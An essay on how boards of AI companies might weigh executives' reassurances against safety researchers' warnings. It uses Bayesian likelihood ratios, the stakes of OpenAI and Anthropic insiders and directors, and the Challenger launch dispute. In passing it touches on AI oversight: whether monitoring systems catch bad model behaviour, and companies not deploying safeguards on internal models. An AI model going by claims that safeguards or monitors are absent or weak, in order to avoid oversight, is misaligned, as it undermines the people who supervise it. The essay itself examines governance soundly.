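# Discounting the motives of executives and safety researchers in boardroom disputes about AI risk

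## How an incentive discount works

An incentive discount means giving a person's claim less weight because that person gains if others believe it. Jurors apply one to a witness who stands to inherit, and doctors apply one to a drug trial that the manufacturer paid for. In companies that build advanced AI systems, the practice comes up when executives and safety researchers give the board opposite accounts of the same system.

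In a typical dispute, executives want to release a model, or to start or continue training one, and they give the board a reassurance that it is safe enough. Safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's systems, give the board a warning that the system is too dangerous for the proposed step. The directors have other jobs and cannot run the tests themselves, but they have some idea of who gains from which answer, since executives hold shares and safety staff have careers and a cause. Fortune (2024) reported that the safety researcher Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had been at odds with its leadership over core priorities "for quite some time" and accused the company of favouring "shiny products" over safety.

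### What the board decides, and on whose word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written policy on models that could cause severe harm, assigns the first review to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel reads the test results and the planned safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can act without the panel. Leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms.

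The Safety and Security Committee sits above all of them. It is the board committee that oversees safety decisions, including model releases. It can require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. So the committee gets its routine briefings, and much of its evidence, from executives who want to launch and have a stake in its decision. Employees can raise concerns about breaches of the policy by a separate route.

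The committee appears to have little help in checking what it hears. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the committee's members are all part-time directors and that no public evidence shows dedicated staff supporting their oversight, though the public record is incomplete. The committee has still used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models too.

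### Three ways an incentive spoils a report

Directors who say that a speaker "has an incentive" may mean that the speaker is intentionally biased, that the speaker sincerely holds a biased view, or that bias arises from how the speaker came to be in the room. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) distinguishes the first two.

Strategic misreporting is saying something one does not believe in order to benefit from it. For example, an executive might read an alarming test result and tell the board that little turned up, or a researcher who privately thinks the danger is small might exaggerate it to protect a budget. Because the liar knows the truth, the remedy is to make lying riskier, through signed statements, audits and protection for colleagues who might contradict the story.

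Motivated reasoning is harder to correct, because the speaker sincerely believes the claim, partly from wanting it to be true. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random, so debaters cannot pick the side they already favour. Debaters' factual beliefs and confidence in the position both shifted towards the side they had drawn. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanged arguments and under a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. A debater defends a motion briefly and an executive defends a product for years, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a boardroom. It is, however, evidence against the idea that paying people to be accurate removes the bias. A better remedy is to take the judgement away from the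 interested person, for instance by fixing the pass mark before the results arrive or by having someone neutral score them.

A selection effect can tilt a group toward one view even when its members are honest and free of wishful thinking, because people who already held that view joined or stayed. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely has a reason to seek work preventing one, and someone who thinks it far-fetched will have fewer qualms about running a company that builds the systems. Each may then report their views honestly, and taking away their pay would not change what they say, because the incentive had already influenced who took the job and who kept it. If critics of the leadership leave, as Leike did, the remaining staff will on average be more comfortable with it, though one resignation is weak evidence about a whole workforce. The useful remedy for this kind of bias is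 to hear from people who were neither hired by the company nor recruited to the safety cause.

A board that misunderstands the problem will choose the wrong remedy. Penalties for false statements won't change what a sincere optimist says, and if the safety team picks an independent scorer from its own circle, that scorer may have the same bias that worried the directors.

### Testimony and evidence that others can check

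All three faults apply to testimony, meaning a claim whose weight depends on trust in the speaker. "This model cannot help an amateur make a weapon" is testimony, no matter who says it. Test questions, the model's answers and the scoring rule are a different kind of evidence when an outside laboratory has them and can rerun the test, because the result should be the same whether or not the person who supplied them owns shares. That person's motives can still affect which tests the laboratory receives, and a director who relies on the laboratory's summary is still relying on testimony, though from a source with different interests.

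OpenAI has moved some way towards checkable assurances, at least on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. A layman can then ask six months later whether any of those conditions has occurred. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It models this documentation on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, so for now directors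 still have to take much of what they hear on trust.

### The arithmetic

How much a word is worth depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if the system is dangerous than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that the report tells the board nothing. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio.

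In an invented example, directors start by putting the chance that a system is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. They believe that safety staff would warn 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 30% of the time if it were not. A warning is therefore three times as likely if the system is dangerous, so hearing one triples the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%.

The directors also believe that executives would reassure them 70% of the time if the system were dangerous and 95% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 70/95, or about 0.74, so a reassurance alone lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 7.6%. If the board receives both reports and they are independent, the ratios multiply to about 2.2 and the chance of danger rises to about 19.7%, nearly double the original 10%.

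The formula does not favour either side, and that outcome depends on the assumption that executives reassure almost regardless of the danger. If executives instead reassure 90% of the time when the system is safe and 30% when it is dangerous, while safety staff warn 95% of the time when it is dangerous and 70% when it is safe, the same pair of reports lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 4.8%.

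Independence is a demanding condition. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* sets out a formal model of several witnesses in which each source responds only to the fact it reports on and is unaffected by what the other sources say. Boardrooms often break this condition. If executives answer every warning with a reassurance, whatever the truth, the reassurance has a ratio of 1 and the directors' estimate stays at 25%. Agreement within one camp can also mislead. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch treat a shared background as a source of partial dependence between witnesses. Five independent warnings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the directors' estimate from 10% to about 96%, but five colleagues repeating one shared judgement should raise it only to 25%.

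Often the speaker is relaying a test result that the directors have not seen. *A defense of Columbo (2010)*, a treatment of probability in forensic work, gives the formula for evidence that reaches a judge through a witness:

P(report | dangerous) = P(report | result) × P(result | dangerous) + P(report | no result) × P(no result | dangerous).

The same formula holds with "safe" in place of "dangerous". Its "lie factor" is the chance that the witness reports a result that never occurred, divided by the chance that the witness correctly reports one that did. It includes honest mistakes as well as inventions. Suppose a model would fail a certain test 80% of the time if dangerous and 10% of the time if safe. Directors who watched it fail would apply a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise their probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 47%. Directors who only hear of the failure, from a witness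 with a lie factor of 0.2, should apply a ratio of 3 and raise theirs to 25%. With that lie factor, the ratio cannot exceed 5, however decisive the test, so better experiments soon stop helping a board that cannot see them.

Directors can rarely base such percentages on a track record, since few boards have watched the same people predict many disasters. *Knowledge through social networks (2024)* describes two fallbacks. A listener can assume that an unknown source is right somewhat more often than not, say 66% of the time, which here would give a warning a ratio of about 1.9 and a chance of danger of about 18%. Or the listener can judge the source by how plausible the claim sounds. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* gives the reasoning for this second method, which is that an implausible message lowers the probability that its source is reliable.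 The method is reasonable but awkward for a board, because directors who already think danger is unlikely will rate whoever reports it as less reliable before considering anyone's motives.

### How far a discount can go

Young and de‐Wit's model shows how the weight of a report changes as suspicion of the speaker grows. A biased speaker says whatever suits their side. An impartial speaker reports the truth if expert and answers at random if not. The invented figures for the safety staff, 90% and 30%, correspond to a speaker with a 0.2 probability of being biased towards warning and a 0.75 probability of being expert. The executives' figures correspond to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.71. The two camps in the example are thus about equally likely to be expert, but the executives are much more likely to be biased. Holding the staff's expertise fixed and varying only the bias gives the following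 results.

| Probability that staff are biased towards warning | Warn if dangerous | Warn if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7 | 43.8% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 56.3% | 1.67 | 15.6% |
| 0.8 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 1.18 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The last column falls towards 10%, where the directors started, and stops there. A discount moves a report towards telling the board nothing, and it never turns the report into evidence for the opposite. A director who thinks "they would say that, so it must be dangerous" has gone past the end of the table. For a reassurance to be a sign of danger, executives would have to reassure more often when the system is dangerous than when it is safe, and a wish to launch gives them no reason to do that. It gives them a reason to reassure in both cases. (Silence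 from someone who normally reassures is a different report, with its own ratio, and speakers who expect a discount may change what they say.)

Ordinary people seem to understand roughly how this works. In Young and de‐Wit's first study, 145 British participants read short dialogues in which a character hears that a new government policy is beneficial or damaging. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supported the government, the opposition or neither side consistently. Participants estimated what the listener should believe, and their average answer was within 0.10 of the model's prediction in every condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the policies and the country were invented, and participants had nothing of their own at stake.

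The ratio also shows why the size of a motive is a poor guide to the size of the discount. An executive's whole fortune might depend on a launch, but she might be able to report only whether the model passed a test that outsiders will rerun. If she reassures the board 95% of the time when the system is safe and 10% of the time when it is dangerous, her reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.2%. A colleague with no shares, who skims the summary and reassures the board 95% of the time either way, gives it no information about the risk. How often someone raises the alarm is no better a guide, since a researcher who warns about 9% of dangerous systems and 3% of safe ones has the same ratio of 3 as the staff who warn about 90% and 30%. A large stake is a reason to ask whether the person would have reported differently if the facts had been different, and the discount should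 depend on the answer.

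## What executives, safety staff and directors stand to gain or lose

A director who wants to discount a report because of the speaker's motives first has to know which answer would benefit the speaker. This can be hard to tell at AI companies, because executives, safety staff and some directors all hold shares, and several stakes that look like reasons to reassure the board could also be reasons to warn it. Most of the figures below date from the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public and OpenAI postponed doing so.

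### Executives' shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion counting employees' options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the company's prospectus that each of the seven founders held roughly 240 million shares and sold 3,378,378 of them in the offering. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold 1.4% of his holding and kept 237,259,602 shares, worth about $19.7 billion at the offer price. A lock-up agreement restricts the founders' further sales for up to 365 days.

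Executives with shareholdings this large have a financial reason to offer reassurance, because a launch brings in revenue and a delay may lower the share price. If a postponed release cut the price by 5% (an invented figure), Amodei would lose about $985 million on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a commitment that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offer price. After those donations, he would personally be about $200 million poorer. The causes he means to support would lose the rest, and he may mind that just as much.

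The same shares can also give their owner a reason to warn about risks. A founder who cannot sell for a year will still own the stock if a reckless release ends in scandal six months later. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so once damages exceed what the company is worth, any further damage costs them nothing as shareholders. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing of a catastrophic incident with damages too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Equity therefore gives its owners a reason to fear an expensive accident, but it adds little to the reason everyone already has to fear the worst disasters.

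The listing also gave executives a stake in timing. In 2025 Amodei received 1,717,000 restricted stock units, worth about $143 million at $83 each. These are promises of shares that vest, or become his, in instalments, and only if the registration for the public offering took effect, according to a companion article in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* series. Before November, a warning serious enough to stop the offering would also have delayed that award, but this particular motive no longer applies.

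### Revenue and committed spending

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion, which is $67.8 billion annualized. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, it could survive a delay of some months, but a long halt in growth would be a greater threat. Its executives know this when they judge whether a model is ready.

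OpenAI is under similar pressure. It took in about $13 billion in 2025, aimed to triple that in 2026 and was still losing money, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. When news spread that its listing might slip to 2027, shares in SoftBank, one of its largest investors, fell 13% in a day. Investors with that much at stake have good reason to pressure management.

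Anthropic's founders have some protection from such pressure. A company they control together holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, so public investors cannot outvote them for being too cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the filing warns investors that this structure may produce decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. An executive who believes that would have a lot to lose by accepting a warning about that work.

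### Reputation, mission and lawsuits

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as safety required and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Because he made the promise publicly, he has more to lose if a rushed release goes wrong. He also has a reason to say that whatever the company releases keeps the promise.

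Executives can have a mission as well. In the same message, Amodei spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and of what AI could do for medicine. Someone who thinks patients will die waiting if AI is delayed has a non-financial reason to favour speed.

Legal exposure can work for or against safety. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Fear of such a suit is a reason to hold back a dangerous system, and fear of shareholders' suits helps to explain why the prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors. But a claimant would use a written warning in the company's files to show that executives knew of the danger, so the same fear is also a reason to keep warnings vague or off the record.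 Similarly, some OpenAI employees stayed out of a Slack channel about a proposed investment because they worried that their words might end up in court, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation of April 2026 carried by Mint. The chief executive had proposed the investment and stood to profit from it.

### Sam Altman's outside holdings

Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary there in 2024 was $66,000. His wealth lies in investments in hundreds of startups, and the Journal found that some of them had struck lucrative deals with OpenAI. A director who looked only at equity in OpenAI could therefore underestimate what he stood to gain from a launch.

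A sizeable part of Altman's net worth is in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. He invested $375 million in it in 2021. More recently he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times Helion's January 2025 valuation of $5.4 billion. OpenAI refused, but it did sign a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited that contract to investors while raising money at a valuation of $15 billion. Altman was recused from OpenAI's decisions about Helion and left Helion's board in March 2026.

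Altman also has a stake in the rocket maker Stoke Space through his family office, and he proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take control of it. He helped start Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company in which OpenAI has invested, though a spokesperson said he owns no equity in it. He has pledged startup shares to JPMorgan as security for a line of credit. After his brief dismissal in 2023, a new board set up an audit committee to review such conflicts and strengthened its policy on them, but never published the details.

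How these holdings affect a judgement about risk depends on the question before the board. Helion gains if AI companies keep needing far more electricity, so Altman has a financial interest in the belief that ever larger systems can be built safely. Whether a particular model ships in March or June matters much less to Helion. His outside interests therefore deserve more weight when he argues about the pace of the whole industry than when he reports on a single release. His borrowing could bias his judgement in either direction, since a general fall in startup prices would hurt him whether a slowdown in AI or an AI disaster caused it.

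Owning no shares also removes a financial reason for caution. Public companies usually pay their chief executives in stock and bar them from large outside stakes, so that they lose money when the company does badly. If a scandal halved the value of each man's company, Altman would lose less money than Amodei, though he could still lose his job. The Journal reported that some shareholders had privately asked whether he should lead OpenAI through a listing. The Decoder, relaying the New York Times, reported that he had called a listing below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", and money alone does not easily explain that interest in the company's price.

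That listing will not happen in 2026. OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, but in September Altman said that going public this year would be "ill-advised" given the safety work to be done (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 for commercial reasons, namely choppy markets and the price Altman wanted. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. Safety may well have been part of the reason, but the delay is weak evidence about his motives because there was already a commercial explanation for it. While the draft prospectus stays confidential, the public has no table of OpenAI insiders'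 holdings to compare with Anthropic's.

### What safety staff own

Safety staff hold the same kind of equity as their colleagues, though people often assume they have no financial stake. Salaries at highly valued startups tend to be modest, and much of an employee's wealth is in options or stock, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*. The extreme case is Christopher Olah, a founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. His remaining 239.5 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, slightly more than Amodei's.

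The best clue to how much ordinary employees own is a scheme in which Anthropic staff pledge shares to charity and the company adds to the gift. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that they may have pledged about $23 billion. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the average participant would have pledged nearly $9 million. Early employees must account for much of the total, and neither figure separates safety staff from everyone else, so a typical safety researcher may own far less.

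Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic before his first stock vested, told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that new employees wait six months for vesting to begin. The options that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, received on joining vested more slowly, a quarter after one year and the rest monthly over three more. Employees also can't sell all their vested stock right away. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit to a sale well in advance, for many at least 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A safety researcher who writes an alarming report this winter will probably still own most of her shares when investors learn of it.

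An employee who cares a great deal about AI safety and not at all about personal wealth still has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high, because of the company's charity scheme. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges, so a pledge of $1 million sends $4 million to charity. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar.

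The money also reaches the outside organisations where safety staff might work next. Groups that hope for donations from Anthropic employees have a reason to go easy on the company, while those whose donors give because they fear catastrophe have a reason to keep finding danger. A director who hears that an expert is "independent" should ask who funds that expert.

### Mission, standing and the risk of dismissal

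People usually suspect safety staff because their careers and convictions give them reasons to warn. A researcher who has spent ten years saying that AI could be catastrophic loses face if the danger fades, and a team that never finds anything will struggle to defend its budget. But people who build safeguards also have a reason to reassure, because they want their safeguards to work. The engineer who designed a monitoring system has a stake in the answer when the board asks whether it catches bad behaviour.

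Peers can also punish people for working with the companies. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, one commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, replied to *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field. The commenter took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly, and had resigned from Constellation, an organisation that many safety researchers belong to. One angry comment does not establish what the community thinks, but it does show that a safety researcher who reassures the public about a company can lose the goodwill of some peers.

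The threat of dismissal mostly discourages warnings. An employee who loses her job normally loses her unvested equity, so a researcher whose managers dislike bad news has a reason to soften it. Executives can negotiate better terms. Rao's contract gives him twelve months' salary and some additional vesting if Anthropic dismisses him without cause, according to another article in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* series. A worker who already expects to be fired may have a motive to raise a warning, since having one on record makes the firing look like retaliation.

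### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and apologised for the provision allowing it. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also dropped the promise from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

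The old terms gave people more reason to stay silent than to offer reassurance. They most affected former staff, who were otherwise the freest to talk, so a board that heard no complaints from them could not tell whether they were content or had signed an agreement to keep quiet.

Employees also needed OpenAI's approval to transfer their units, and by May 2025 some who wanted to donate theirs had been waiting for more than a year. OpenAI said it was only keeping its list of owners in order. The people who described the problem asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. In November 2025 the company opened a donation window for current and former staff, with units valued at about $483 each, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Even vested equity was worth less to its owners than the same amount in cash, partly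 because OpenAI decided when they could use it.

### Directors' own interests

Under a policy adopted in September 2026, Anthropic pays its outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock. That may matter little to a director with another large income, but some directors have also invested their own money in the company. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026. A company that he owns with his wife paid $9,999,614 for Anthropic shares, according to another article in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* series, and the 169,770 ordinary shares now listed under its name were worth about $14.1 million at the offer price.

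According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan is one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee. The other, Christopher Liddell, held 9,410 stock units before the offering and, with his wife, had expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in it. These sums are tiny compared with the founders', but both directors with special responsibility for safety gain when the share price rises. A third director, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares, though she disclaims personal ownership of them.

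Anthropic has tried to keep the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its directors, from having a financial stake in the company. They earn $400,000 a year in cash, may not own Anthropic shares, and cannot receive pay that depends on its profits. But the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund that holds nearly 850 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund can receive more if the company's valuation rises far enough. Shah gains nothing personally from a higher share price, but the fund would have more to give away.

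At OpenAI, investors who had doubts about Altman suggested Bret Taylor, the board's chair, as a possible successor. Taylor has publicly backed Altman, but the prospect of succeeding him may give Taylor a personal interest in how Altman fares, which could bias him for or against Altman.

Christiano's interests are different. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Publishing those numbers gave him a reputational reason to lean towards warning. But he also wrote that he joined because OpenAI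 could greatly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and signs that it was doing so would vindicate him against his critics.

The recusal announced with Christiano's appointment as an OpenAI director covers his work for the US government. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In that role he will stand aside from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", according to the OpenAI Foundation. This protects the government's tests from his interests as a director. The announcement lists no OpenAI board decision from which he must step back, so he can take part in the committee's judgements on releases.

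All directors have reason to fear blame. A director who overrules a written warning and turns out to be wrong will have to explain that decision for years, whereas delaying a harmless model annoys investors but causes no visible disaster. This should make directors lean towards caution. However, after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, he soon returned and a new board was formed. A director who remembers that may be more afraid of confronting the chief executive than of approving a release.

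The table gives the likely direction of each stake. These are judgements about incentives, and they do not show how far any person's opinion has moved.

| Party | Stake | Likely direction | Possible opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Founders' equity | Reassurance | Warning, if an accident could sink the price before they can sell |
| Executives | Revenue and spending commitments | Reassurance | Warning, if customers would leave after an accident |
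| Executives | Reputation for caution | Warning | Reassurance, to show that past promises were kept |
| Executives | Legal exposure | Warning in public filings | Silence or vagueness in internal records |
| Altman | Outside holdings such as Helion | Reassurance about the industry's growth | Warning, if a disaster would drag down startup prices |
| Altman | Keeping his post | Reassurance, to satisfy investors | Warning, if a failure would cost him the job |
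| Safety staff | Equity, including shares pledged to charity | Reassurance | Warning, as for founders |
| Safety staff | Mission, standing and the field's importance | Warning | Reassurance about safeguards they built |
| Safety staff | Risk of dismissal | Reassurance or silence | Warning, if a record of it offers protection |
| Outside safety groups | Donations | Depends on the donor | Depends on the donor |
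| Directors | Stock awards and investments | Reassurance | Warning, to protect the investment from a scandal |
| Directors | Ties to the safety community | Warning | Reassurance, to justify having joined |
| Directors | Fear of blame | Warning | Reassurance, to avoid a fight with the chief executive |

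## The case for discounting executives' reassurances

Some of the people who most distrust executives' reassurances used to receive them as board members. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and they left when he returned. In their 2024 essay for The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought OpenAI had been the company most likely to govern itself well, because a nonprofit with a public mission controlled the business and the board had a duty to uphold that mission. They argued that governments should regulate AI companies because even that arrangement had failed.

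The two former directors cited Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff as bad signs since their departure, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The new board agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected their account of events at OpenAI. One company's history is weak evidence for a general rule, and two directors who lost a fight with a chief executive have their own reasons to blame the system. Still, few other critics have firsthand knowledge of how such a board gets its information.

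Nine days later, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) extended the complaint to the whole industry. Time reported that eleven of the open letter's thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures would not change this. They said the companies knew a lot about their systems' limits and the quality of their safeguards but had only weak obligations to share it. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from taking their concerns to anyone except the company, and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

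The signatories asked companies to stop penalising criticism about risk and to let staff voice it openly. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protection for people who go public after other routes fail. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave his name, was still warning in September 2026 and put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

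More recent critics make similar charges. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that several employees of frontier AI companies feared their executives would choose profit over safety and thought them "out of touch" with the risks. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also accused management of putting the technology race first, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Outsiders cannot check either side's claims while the models remain secret, as Inc. Russia points out, and the researchers disagree among themselves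 about whether technical controls will keep up.

Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes a more specific charge by two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they run internally. A board could check this by asking for a list of those safeguards. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) predicts that Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei will say whatever suits their immediate interest and abandon promises that become inconvenient. Karpf doesn't side with the safety researchers either, and calls them ideologues.

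### From the stakes to the discount

The argument starts with financial incentives, most of which favor reassurance, no matter who owns the shares. A successful warning may protect a researcher's budget and reputation, but it won't earn her billions.

Executives also have power over their opponents and, as with OpenAI's safety committee, over much of the evidence that directors see. Toner said in 2024 that the old board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her successors replied that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes memos in which Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, alleged that Altman had deceived colleagues about internal safety protocols. Fortune reported Toner's claim that Altman also lied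 to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. These allegations come from people who wanted Altman removed, but they show how much a board depends on the executive it supervises.

Directors could easily miss how this control weakens their evidence. Take the invented safety staff from the earlier example, who warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones. If managers block half of all warnings, whatever their merit, a warning that gets through still has a likelihood ratio of 3, but silence becomes much weaker evidence of safety. Hearing no warning lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.6% when every warning reaches the board, but only to about 6.7% when managers block half of them. Directors who suspect such filtering should give full weight to the warnings they hear and take less reassurance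 from silence.

Executives and the public can have different limits on acceptable risk because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model on schedule would earn an executive $10 million and a disaster would cost him $500 million. On money alone, he should favour release if the chance of disaster is below 2%. If the release is worth $500 million to the public and a disaster would cost the public $100 billion, the public's limit is 0.5%. If the true risk is 1%, an honest executive who has estimated it correctly can still call the model safe enough, because "safe enough" includes a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. A board can avoid part of this problem by asking executives for the probability of disaster and setting the limit itself.

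The critics conclude that executives would reassure the board whether or not the warning was right, so the board should treat the warning as unanswered. The premises don't support this conclusion, because having a motive to reassure does not mean that executives always do. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards. If executives sometimes refuse to release a model, their approval of another is some evidence that the model is safe. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for a general slowdown, though it is easier for executives to warn about an industry than to tell their own board that their model is not ready.

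### The Challenger launch

The classic case of managers overruling a technical warning is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people who had argued about that joint the night before the launch.

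Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest earlier flight, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past the first ring and left soot behind it. That evening Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall and Kennedy centres. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

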